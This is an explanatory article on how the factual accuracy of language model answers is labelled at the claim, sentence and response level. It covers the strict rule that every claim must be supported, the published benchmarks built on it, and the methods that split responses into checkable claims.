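# Sentence-level and response-level factuality labels for language model outputs, and the rule that every claim must be supported

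## Labels for claims, sentences and whole responses

A factuality label is a judgment of whether a piece of text agrees with some body of evidence. Researchers and companies label the output of language models because these models produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence contradicts or does not support. A single name or date can be labeled right or wrong, but most answers are longer. A paragraph about a bridge or a court case may contain twenty statements. If nineteen are supported and one is not, an evaluator could reasonably fail the whole paragraph, score it 95%, or label each statement separately.

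Published test sets label errors at different levels. According to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set that marks errors phrase by phrase, HaluEval has one label for each response, LLM-AggreFact has one for each sentence, and in RAGTruth human annotators marked the specific words at fault. In *Mycelium*, a survey of such test sets, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that scores obtained at different levels are not directly comparable, even when they are all called "hallucination detection". In their example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotation it is compared with marks characters, words, names or sentences.

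### The terms and an example

A response is the whole text that a model returns to one request. The source is the document or set of documents used to check the response. A claim is one statement in the response that a checker can test by itself. A unit is a piece of the response that gets its own label, and it may be a claim, a sentence or a span (a marked run of words). A unit is supported if a checker can find all of its content in the source or infer it directly from the source. Text is attributable if an identified source supports it.

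This example uses an invented source: "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, is 410 metres long, was designed by Ada Lindqvist, and was closed for repairs from 1978 to 1980." A model with access to this source responds: "The Harrow Bridge, designed by Ada Lindqvist, opened in 1932. It is 410 metres long. It closed in 1978 for repairs and reopened in 1981. It is well worth a visit."

| Claim | Sentence | Label |
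|---|---|---|
| Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge | 1 | supported |
| The Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 | 1 | supported |
| The Harrow Bridge is 410 metres long | 2 | supported |
| The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978 | 3 | supported |
| The reason for the closure was repairs | 3 | supported |
| The Harrow Bridge reopened in 1981 | 3 | unsupported |

The supported share is the fraction of claims that are supported, here five of six, or 83%. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on repairing long answers, calls this quantity "factual precision" and defines it as supported units divided by all units, where a unit counts as supported only if at least one passage backs it beyond debate. A checker who treated "closed in 1978 for repairs" as one claim would get four out of five, or 80%. Two of the three sentences are supported, or 67%, because one of the third sentence's three claims is unsupported.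 The response as a whole fails the strict rule, which requires every claim to be supported.

The fourth sentence is an opinion and stays out of both counts. Excluding opinions is a convention, but one common enough that the test set ANAH, as Belikova and Rykov describe it, has a separate "No Fact" label for sentences without checkable content. An evaluator who instead marked the fourth sentence as unsupported would report two of four sentences, or 50%.

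Deciding whether a unit is supported takes more than matching words. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that much of the later work refers to. The checker takes a statement s and the passages P that the system supplied with it, and asks whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense by itself, so "It is 410 metres long" becomes a statement about the Harrow Bridge. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The statement tested is that George Harrison was 25 when that album came out. The source passage gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. The statement still passes, because the reader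 can do the subtraction.

The claim about the reopening date depends on an assumption that isn't in the source, for example that the repairs ended on the last night of 1980 and traffic returned the next morning, in 1981. The claim therefore fails under the instructions in an earlier version of the same work, where Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) told annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys.

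### Attributable text and true text

Suppose the source contains a misprint and the Harrow Bridge is actually 401 metres long. The response's second sentence is then false but still attributable, because it reports the source faithfully. Now suppose the response had also said, correctly, that the bridge carries two lanes of traffic. Nothing in the source supports that claim, so it is not attributable to the source.

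Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual. Their framework takes the source as given and leaves its quality to other measures. This seems right for a summary of a news article, because the summariser's job is to report what the article says, even if the article is wrong. But a reader who wants to know the length of a bridge also needs the source to be correct.

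Belikova and Rykov classify a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. The source contradicts the 1981 reopening on any natural reading, but leaves the two lanes of traffic undetermined. A plain supported/unsupported label combines contradicted and undetermined claims, which does no harm when the goal is to measure attribution but can do a great deal of harm when the goal is to measure truth.

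*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the labelling rule matters. A human annotator labelled 900 answers to trivia-style questions from three small models as factually correct or not, consulting outside material when the short reference answer was not enough to decide. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81). Seven language models then labelled the same answers under different prompts. When told to check whether the reference answer supported each response, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the roughly 500 answers that the human annotator had labelled correct as hallucinated. When told to judge factual correctness and distinguish what the reference omits from what it contradicts, GPT-5.4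 flagged only 76 of them, but the number of incorrect answers it missed rose from 4 to 47.

True additions account for a good part of the excess. Removing them from a set of answers lowered the false-positive rate under the support prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to other settings, because the reference answers in these tests are short and almost any elaboration goes beyond them. A full encyclopedia article would cover more of what a model is likely to add. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 84 answers with the same support prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine which standard the checker applied.

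Valjakka and colleagues write the two standards as rules for the whole answer. Under the support standard, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not entail. Under the factual standard, it is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or at least one specific claim that is false. Under both rules, one bad claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination, and the rules differ only in which claims count as bad. The choice of unit is therefore separate from the choice of standard, and checking smaller units does not correct a wrong standard. Even the factual rule can label a true answer a hallucination. If the reference misprints 401 metres as 410, a model that correctly gives 401 would count as hallucinating because it contradicts the reference.

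### Who asks for which label

The figures of 83% and 67% and the failing label are all correct for the Harrow Bridge response. They answer different people's questions.

A developer who wants to repair the system needs to know where the error is, and a percentage is little help with that. The sentence labels identify the third sentence as the problem. The claim labels show that the checker tested the reopening date and found it unsupported, and a span label would mark "1981" as the word to change. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that marks errors at the span level. It breaks a sentence into facts of increasing detail and checks each against the source. For example, an answer might place enoki cultivation in northern China when the source supports only China. The facts "enoki is a mushroom" and "enoki is cultivated in China" pass, but the more detailed fact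 fails, so the detector marks the words added in that last step.

Marking the exact location of an error is harder to do reliably, however. Rykov and colleagues had two people mark errors in 100 long answers, and the two agreed only moderately on the exact characters (a kappa of 0.58). Against the reconciled human labels, the automatic pipeline scored 0.87 on sentences and 0.57 on spans, using F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Part of the trouble is that errors have no clear boundaries. One annotator might mark "1981" and another "reopened in 1981", and both would be right. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations of the same texts and found that in 22% of them one person's marking lay inside the other's. Most people agree on where a sentence begins and ends, which is one reason to keep labeling sentences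 even though a sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims, as the third one here does.

The failing label is more useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on the answer. Someone who means to copy the paragraph into a guidebook, and has no time to check it, gains little from learning that five sixths of it is supported, because they can't tell from that figure which sixth is not. Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators about the entire output for a similar reason, that one unattributable span makes the whole output unattributable. They acknowledged that some applications would need finer measures, and that the choice between labelling sentences and labelling whole utterances depends on the use. The failing label can also be too harsh. It would lead a reader who only wants the length of the bridge to discard a supported answer because of a date they never asked about.

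An evaluator ranking models over hundreds or thousands of responses may report the average share of supported claims or the strict score, which is the percentage of responses that pass the strict rule. The two measures can rank the models differently. A chart that OpenAI published with its GPT-5 system card (a document describing the tests a company ran on a model), *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, nearly shows this, though its models are now old. The model o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o on claims, with 12.7% incorrect against 12.9%, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Both gaps are small, and the response figure leaves out minor errors, so the severity threshold changes along with the unit. Where the difference between models was large, the unit did not affect the order. The model gpt-5-thinking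 had the lowest rate on both measures, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses.

OpenAI has continued to report both kinds of figure. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, again gives the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error, as judged by a grading model with web access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "response-level hallucination rate", which counts a response if it contains any error, and a second figure for whether the model repeats the specific error a user reported. Users had flagged the test conversations for factual mistakes, so the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use. All of these figures measure factual error rather than support from a given source, so none of them is a strict attribution score.

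The steps are the same whoever is asking. The evaluator first sets the standard by deciding what counts as the source, whether the label is about support or truth, and which sentences need a label. The next step is to split the response into units. A checker, either a person or a model, then compares each unit with the source and labels it. The evaluator combines those labels into the share of units that pass or a single verdict for the response, and interprets the result in light of the earlier choices. Belikova and Rykov point out that localized labels can usually be merged into a label for the sentence or the response, but finding the claim that made a response fail from the response's label alone requires splitting and checking the text again.

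## The rule that everything in a response must be supported

The strict rule turns a list of claim labels into one label for the response. Suppose a response contains n claims that need support. Let sᵢ = 1 if claim i is supported and sᵢ = 0 if it is not. The label of the response is then

y = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

The product equals the minimum because each sᵢ is either 0 or 1, so y is 1 only when every claim is supported. The Harrow Bridge response has five supported claims and one unsupported claim (the 1981 reopening), so y = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If checkers could score a claim 0.5, the two formulas could give different results. Two such claims would have a product of 0.25 and a minimum of 0.5.

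Grouping the claims differently leaves y unchanged, provided that a sentence passes only when all of its claims pass. The supported share of the bridge response depended on how the checker split it, but the response fails the strict rule under every split. Adding a claim can never raise y, because it only multiplies y by 0 or 1. Making an answer longer therefore never improves a model's strict score, so evaluators who use the rule have to guard against answers that say very little.

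### Three versions of the rule

Rashkin and colleagues defined their "According to P, s" test only for single sentences. Under their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a sentence is attributable if it meets four conditions:

- The system provides a set of passages P along with the sentence.
- A reader can interpret the sentence in its context, meaning the earlier conversation and the time of speaking.
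- The full meaning of the sentence in that context is a declarative statement that makes sense by itself once the time is known.
- The statement passes the "According to P, s" test at a chosen level of confidence.

Whether a passage supports a sentence can depend on when a system produces the sentence. A passage that dates George Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if a system produces that sentence in 2021, but not in 2010.

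Rashkin and colleagues report the attributable percentage only among outputs that annotators could interpret, so it can understate how much a model improved. In one question-answering test, extra training on the task raised a small model's score from 82.6% to 87.9%. The training also raised the share of outputs that annotators could interpret from 43% to 99%. The share of all outputs that were both interpretable and attributable therefore rose from about 36% to 87%.

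Rashkin and colleagues' formal definition covers only single sentences. They expected extending it to whole responses to be fairly straightforward, but did not do so. The extension would have required new definitions of a response's full meaning and of a standalone statement with several sentences. Their annotators still judged whole outputs. They first read the output with the source hidden and decided whether they could interpret it, then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported all of the information. The rule that everything must be supported is therefore part of the annotation instructions. Following it is not quite equivalent to applying the formal definition to each sentence, because an annotator can also object to the way supported sentences combine.

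Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) state the rule for sentences in *HAGRID*, a set of questions with cited answers. They gave GPT-3.5 a question with relevant Wikipedia passages and asked for an answer that cited the passages by number. Annotators judged each sentence. An answer is attributable if all its sentences are attributable, and informative if at least one is informative, which roughly means useful as a reply to the question. In the notation above, the attributable label is a minimum and the informative label is a maximum, so an extra sentence cannot raise the first or lower the second.

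| HAGRID answers | Attributable | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 547 of 754 (73%) | 2,704 of 3,214 (84%) |
| Development set | 826 of 1,157 (71%) | 1,179 of 1,318 (90%) |

The gap between the columns is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was better at being useful than at citing. An answer needs only one informative sentence to be labeled informative, but every sentence must be supported for it to be labeled attributable. The columns also cover different numbers of answers, because checking attribution took three to five times as long and the budget did not cover checking all of them.

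*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to claims. Its test has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an instruction to answer from that document alone. A response is accurate if every claim in it is grounded in the prompt or needs no grounding. One ungrounded claim that carries information makes the response inaccurate. Three language models judge the responses, and the basic score is the average of the percentages that each judge rates accurate.

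The best model in the original results scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version that kept the requests and the rule but changed the judge models and slightly revised their instructions. The best of 15 newer models then scored 74.2%. The new judges may have been stricter, so the lower score does not show that models had become worse at keeping to a document.

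Other papers state the rule similarly. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) calls a response attributable if textual evidence supports all of it. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) requires the cited evidence to fully support every claim in a response, although its test has checkers label one claim at a time. A prompt in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the rule as a true-or-false field that is true only if every sentence is supported or needs no support.

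### Which claims need support

The formula covers only the claims that need support, so the choice of exemptions can decide the label. If the last date in the bridge response is corrected to 1980, every factual claim is supported, and the label can depend on whether the only other sentence, "It is well worth a visit," is exempt.

One of the judge prompts written by Jacovi and colleagues has a separate label for sentences that need no factual attribution, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. The corrected response passes under that prompt, but it would probably fail under the instructions of Rashkin and colleagues. One of their examples of an unattributable response calls Louis XIV "a very good person", and they explain that this is an opinion the document does not support.

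The exemption for opinions seems right when the opinion is plainly the response's own, because there is no fact to look up. It should not extend to reported opinions, since "Engineers consider the bridge a masterpiece" is a factual claim about engineers. It should also cover only the opinion, not the rest of the sentence. "The longest bridge in the county is well worth a visit" includes a claim about length, and a checker who gives each sentence one label could leave that claim unchecked.

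Evaluations differ on whether common knowledge needs support. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines that write cited answers. They required support for every statement about the external world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempted little more than statements about the system itself and questions to the user. *WinSyn* (2026), a method for testing question answering on company documents, counts trivially true statements as supported.

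Requiring support even for trivial knowledge does little harm under Liu and colleagues' measure, the share of sentences with full support, because one unsupported truism lowers that share slightly. Under the rule that everything in a response must be supported, the same truism fails the whole response, so a narrow exemption for trivial knowledge is easier to defend there.

*RankJudge* (2026), which checks chatbot replies against a reference document, goes further and leaves out most claims that something is absent or untrue, on the grounds that a checker cannot verify absence one claim at a time. This exemption is risky because a negative claim such as "The bridge has never needed major repairs" can mislead a reader as easily as a positive one. If the source doesn't mention repairs, the claim should fail.

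### Partial support, contradiction and silence

A partly supported claim gets 0. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source says that the New York subway opened in 1904 and the response says "late 1904", so the response fails because of the word "late". Another of their responses also fails because it lists six basketball players as winners of four all-star awards each, when the source gives four awards to only two of them.

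Splitting the list of players into six claims would at least separate the two supported claims from the four unsupported ones, but splitting does not always help. *Peerify* (2026), a test set of claims from peer reviews, gives the example of a reviewer who says that a method outperforms all baselines (the methods it is compared with) when the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. This sentence is too strong and contains no smaller claim that a checker could pass, so a checker who applies the strict rule has to fail it. *WinSyn* would give half credit for evidence that is related but incomplete, while Li and colleagues reduced the three-way labels in some of their source data to two, attributable and not attributable.

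In a pilot study, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate unattributable replies into those that were relevant but unsupported, those that contradicted the evidence and those that were off topic. They gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. The strict label does not require this distinction, since all three kinds of reply fail. It may still be useful to someone correcting the response, because a contradicted date needs replacing, while an unmentioned fact may only need another source.

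An all-or-nothing rule can count only contradictions, as Cheng and colleagues do in a separate test with questions about images. A response fails if any claim contradicts the image, common knowledge or a list of facts that annotators wrote for the question. This is a reasonable way to look for errors, but it does not measure attribution, because a response can pass with extra details that no source supports.

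### Support from several sources

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. It cites one page that mentions only the cardiovascular benefit and another that mentions only cholesterol. They count the sentence as fully supported because the two pages together cover all of it. Kamalloo and colleagues require every cited passage to contain enough evidence for the sentence. The cycling sentence would fail under a literal reading of their instruction, since neither page is sufficient alone.

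Combining the sources is more common. The P in the AIS definition is a set of passages, Li and colleagues join all the evidence for a claim before checking it, and one of the FACTS Grounding prompts instructs judges to combine several excerpts if necessary. Combining sources is also the better way to decide whether a response is supported. The HAGRID requirement does catch a real fault, the use of citations that contribute nothing, but it gives that fault the same label as missing evidence. Some of the 27% to 29% of HAGRID answers marked unattributable may therefore have been fully supported but over-cited. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring the citations separately. They calculate the proportion of citations that support their sentence, and count a partly supporting citation only if the sentence needs it.

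Evaluators also have to decide where a checker may look for support. In HAGRID, an uncited sentence shares the citation of the next cited sentence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It looked for support first in the citations immediately after a claim, then in the response's other citations, and finally in pages the system had found but not cited. A substantial fraction of claims were supported only by a citation elsewhere in the response. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, support for 14% to 53% of claims came from the uncited pages. Upwards of 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these places, and those claims were less often true.

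The same response could therefore pass when judged against everything the system found, but fail when judged against only the nearest citation. The AIS definition excludes uncited pages, since the system has to provide P along with the sentence. This makes sense for readers who want to check the answer, because they can't use a page they never see. It is less clear whether a citation two sentences away should count, and this probably depends on how much searching the reader is expected to do.

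### Responses with little or nothing to check

If a response makes no checkable claims, the product has no factors. By convention an empty product equals 1, so a reply such as "I don't know about that" passes the strict rule automatically. (The minimum of an empty list has no value of its own, and an evaluator who uses that formula has to set it to 1.)

Dziri and colleagues gave such replies a third label, "generic", because they thought a metric should not penalize an acknowledgment or an admission of ignorance as heavily as a misleading statement. Among about 12,000 replies from early dialogue models, annotators found 23.5% fully attributable, 70.1% not attributable and 6.4% generic. Counting the generic replies as passes would raise the strict score from 23.5% to 29.9%, and excluding them would raise it to 25.1%.

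The difference is larger for a system that often declines to answer. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the search engine NeevaAI gave no response to 22.7% of queries, while the other three declined fewer than 0.5%. If unanswered queries had automatically passed, NeevaAI would have gained almost 23 percentage points from them.

Evasive answers make claims, so a separate label does not catch them. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The response says that wind energy is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The report supports every part of this, but the user learns almost nothing. Another evasive response says that a company's revenue fell because the company faced challenges.

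Their remedy is an eligibility filter. Each judge model lists the instructions in the user's request, ranks them by importance, and checks whether the response follows them, using a second response as a baseline. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. A response is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues, and an ineligible response counts as inaccurate however well supported it is. With e = 1 for an eligible response and e = 0 for an ineligible one, the label becomes

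y = e × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Jacovi and colleagues report that the filter reduced scores by 1% to 5%. This changed the order at the top. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which went from 85.6% to 83.6%. The adjusted score no longer measures only attribution, because a model can lose points either for unsupported claims or for ignoring the request. Jacovi and colleagues publish the scores before and after the adjustment, so readers can separate the two effects.

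The filter removes a response only when all three judges agree, so it catches only the worst ones. An answer that gives two of a report's six disadvantages might well pass. A stricter requirement is possible when someone has listed in advance what a good answer contains. In the image test by Cheng and colleagues, annotators mark certain facts as essential, and an accurate response must cover those facts and avoid contradictions.

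| Image test | No contradictions | Covers essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

GPT-5 is ahead if the score only penalizes errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly ahead if the score also requires coverage, but that difference is within the margin of error. The drawback of this approach is that annotators have to write a list of facts for every question.

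### Arguments for the rule

The main argument for the strict rule is that a reader usually can't tell which claim is unsupported. Liu and colleagues give the example of a response which states that the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet. The NASA page it cites says that the telescope confirmed its first exoplanet, which is a different achievement. Someone who asks about the telescope's recent discoveries probably doesn't know enough to notice the error.

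Readers may not be able to tell from the way an answer reads whether it is reliable. In an early 2023 audit of four search engines, Liu and colleagues found that the responses people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. An audit this small is only thin evidence for a general pattern.

This argument is weaker if the reader can see each claim's label. A response with one sentence marked as unsupported is still useful, so there is less reason to reject all of it. But the labels have to be accurate enough to trust, and they don't help a reader who sees only plain text.

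A second argument for the strict rule is that a single unsupported claim can cause serious harm. Suppose a response about a medicine makes ten claims and nine are supported, but the tenth gives the dose as 50 milligrams when the source gives 5. The supported share is 90%, yet a patient who follows the response takes ten times the right dose. The nine supported claims don't reduce the harm, and may increase it by making the response look careful. The strict rule fails this response, but it would also fail one whose only error was a misspelled manufacturer's name, because it doesn't account for how dangerous an error is.

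### Arguments against the rule

The rule gives a response with one unsupported claim the same score as a response with ten, so a developer who reduces the number from ten per response to one has improved the system a great deal but still gets a strict score of zero. Defenders of the rule can reply that little has changed for a reader, who still has to check the whole response, but this is only partly convincing because ten errors are more likely than one to affect something the reader cares about. Developers can also report the average of the claim labels next to the strict score.

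Trivial errors also count the same as serious ones. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a description of a photograph of a mural. The response covers all four essential facts but fails because it places the artist's signature in white text in the corner of the mural, when the signature is in black text below the mural.

An evaluation could count only serious errors, as OpenAI does when it reports responses with at least one major error, but someone would have to decide which errors are serious, and the answer depends on the reader. The position of a signature is trivial to most people but could matter to someone cataloguing the artist's work. Cheng and colleagues had already marked the signature as a non-essential fact, but they use that distinction only to decide what a response must include. A response fails if it contradicts any fact, essential or not. They could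 have excused the signature error without collecting new labels, but they would also have excused errors in facts that annotators had wrongly thought unimportant.

Another concern is that the rule may penalize good writing that uses outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to texts written by people and found that only 54.1% of the interpretable reference summaries in a set of news articles, and only 15.6% of the human replies in a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, were attributable to their sources. One summary of a football story mentioned that the club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article did not say. The writers had not set out to stay within the source. Journalists could assume that readers knew the league table, and the people in the conversations were free to add their own thoughts. The low figures therefore don't mean that the texts were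 bad, and a strict attribution label is a poor measure of quality when outside knowledge is welcome.

Even for summaries, the label favors copying. Summaries from a system that selected sentences from the article were attributable in 99.4% of interpretable cases, against 87.2% for a system that wrote its own sentences. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying also explains the negative correlation they found, because copied text matches its source but may not fit the question. An eligibility filter removes the worst of these answers, but it gives a well-written summary no credit over a copied one that barely passes.

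## Splitting a response into claims that can be checked

The formula for the strict rule starts from a list of n claims, but a language model returns prose. Evaluators usually have a second language model, called the splitter, turn the prose into a list by following written instructions. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares several automatic methods and describes them all as versions of one split-and-check approach. However, the methods split responses quite differently, so the same response can pass under one method and fail under another.

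### From prose to a list

Most methods begin by splitting the response into sentences, which ordinary software can do using the punctuation. The Harrow Bridge response has four sentences. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a splitter that stores some of the surrounding text with each sentence, because a reader who sees only "It is 410 metres long" can't tell what "it" refers to.

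The splitter then removes anything that can't be checked, which here is "It is well worth a visit". If only part of a sentence can't be checked, the splitter should cut just that part, so "The elegant Harrow Bridge is 410 metres long" becomes "The Harrow Bridge is 410 metres long". Even people need practice to make these judgements consistently. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

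The next step is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a sentence or claim so that a checker can understand it without the surrounding text. For example, "It" becomes "The Harrow Bridge". The splitter can then divide each sentence into claims.

| Sentence | With its context restored | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Harrow Bridge, designed by Ada Lindqvist, opened in 1932 | Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow Bridge; the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 |
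| 2 | The Harrow Bridge is 410 metres long | The Harrow Bridge is 410 metres long |
| 3 | The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978 for repairs and reopened in 1981 | The Harrow Bridge closed in 1978; the reason for the closure was repairs; the Harrow Bridge reopened in 1981 |
| 4 | (set aside) | none |

The last step is to remove duplicates. Suppose the splitter had also returned "The Harrow Bridge shut in 1978". Keeping it would raise the supported share from five of six (83%) to six of seven (86%), although the response has not improved. A second copy of the 1981 claim would lower the share to five of seven (71%). If the checker gives both copies the same verdict, the strict label stays the same in either case, because multiplying by the same 0 or 1 twice gives the same result as multiplying once.

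Not every method follows this order. Some divide a sentence first and restore the context afterwards, and some do everything in a single prompt.

### What the main methods extract and leave out

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established this way of scoring long answers. A language model breaks each sentence of a biography into "atomic facts", and the score is the share of these facts supported by a source such as Wikipedia (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*). The method suited biographies, which contain little besides facts. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out that it leaves pronouns in place, producing facts such as "His notable film credits include The Game", and that it extracts opinions as well as facts. FActScore would probably extract a seventh, unsupported fact from the last sentence of the bridge response.

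SAFE, a 2024 successor to FActScore, reuses its splitting prompt, then adds a step to rewrite vague claims and another to drop irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that the last step sometimes removes verifiable claims. Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state, include every modifier needed to identify it, and could be confirmed by a reliable outside source. This excludes advice, hypotheticals, opinions and personal experiences. The splitter works on one sentence at a time but also reads up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns as it extracts claims.

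Song and colleagues asked three people to compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. This margin is not very surprising, because they were looking for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce. The number of claims is more telling, because it varies sensibly with the kind of text. VeriScore extracted about 2.3 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 from short stories.

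Claimify works in stages. A language model first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and, if necessary, rewrites it to keep only that part. The model then looks for ambiguity, either in a reference ("They will update the policy next year") or in the grammar, and tries to resolve it from the question and the nearby sentences. An ambiguity counts as resolved if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Finally, the model divides the sentence into claims. It puts any context it inferred in square brackets, so a checker can see which words were not in the original sentence.

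If readers would not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Suppose the bridge response had said "Lindqvist worked with Berta Holm, and she died before the bridge opened." Nobody can tell who died, so Claimify would also drop the clear claim that the two worked together. Depending on the language model, Claimify dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason. Dropping them is better than guessing, but an evaluator who uses the strict rule should not count dropped sentences as passed. It would be more honest to give them a separate "not checked" label.

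Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *FaStfact* that many faults come from giving the splitter one sentence at a time. SAFE extracted 57 claims from one 19-sentence response, and they judged 39 of them faulty. Many of these were repetitions, because a splitter given only one sentence can't check whether an earlier one made the same point. It also can't extract a claim that depends on several sentences. FaStfact therefore gives the splitter a chunk of many sentences, or the whole response, and extracts verifiable claims in a single pass with no later revision. An answer as short as the bridge response would fit in a single chunk.

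Wan and colleagues collected 400 long responses and had people correct the claim lists. FaStfact's claim count differed from the human count by an average of 3.4 per response, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore and 14.3 for SAFE. FaStfact's count was closest to the human count when the chunk held 28 sentences or more. The human lists appear to be edited versions of FaStfact's own output, which would favor FaStfact. Lists with the same number of claims can also contain different claims.

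For an average response, annotators left 14.8 of FaStfact's claims unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2 that it had missed. The added claims made up about 12% of the final lists.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the claims that several methods produced with reference lists from two test sets. On Wan and colleagues' set, VeriScore had an F1 score of 47 out of 100 and SAFE had 57. On the other set, VeriScore had 78 and SAFE had 59. Zheng and colleagues matched claims by similar wording, so a method could lose points for phrasing a claim differently or dividing it more finely. Even so, the change in ranking suggests that there is no single correct list of claims, and that a method's score depends heavily on who wrote the reference list.

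### How well Claimify did

Metropolitansky and Larson test three properties directly, so they don't need a reference list. They took 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot and used GPT-4o to split them with every method. They compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which divides a sentence and restores its context in one prompt.

A claim is entailed if it must be true whenever the response is true, so checking entailment catches invented claims. To catch omissions, the evaluators measure coverage. They break each sentence into pieces of information, called elements, and check which ones appear in the claims. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements, which are that the flag is iconic, that it has 50 stars, and that it has 13 stripes. A good splitter keeps the last two and leaves out the first. A splitter that returns "The American flag has numerous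 stars and stripes" has found a factual claim in the sentence but missed the number of stars and the number of stripes.

The decontextualisation test checks whether missing context would change a claim's verdict. Suppose a podcast episode about electric vehicles describes a clash between the host's free-market views and John Smith's support for government regulations. A web search for the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may find Smith opposing regulation of something else, because the claim doesn't mention electric vehicles. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence with both versions, and compared the results. A claim passes if it was missing no context, or if the original led to the same verdict as the fullest version on suitable evidence.

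| Method | Claims that are entailed | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify has the best balance, and its main advantage is coverage. VeriScore's claims nearly always follow from the response, but they miss 44% of the verifiable elements, probably in part because VeriScore defines "verifiable" more narrowly. DnD misses the fewest elements, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the response. The differences in the context column, which uses evidence from Google, are small. With evidence from Bing, Claimify's lead over VeriScore on this measure was not statistically significant.

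In that column, a claim can fail even if its verdict doesn't change. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" is shortened from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Both versions may be supported, but the support for the shorter one may come from a page about someone who designs buildings. The verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. In 6.5% of cases the shorter claim passed and the fuller one failed, and in 5.0% the reverse happened. Some of these changes may come from the search engine returning different pages for different wording.

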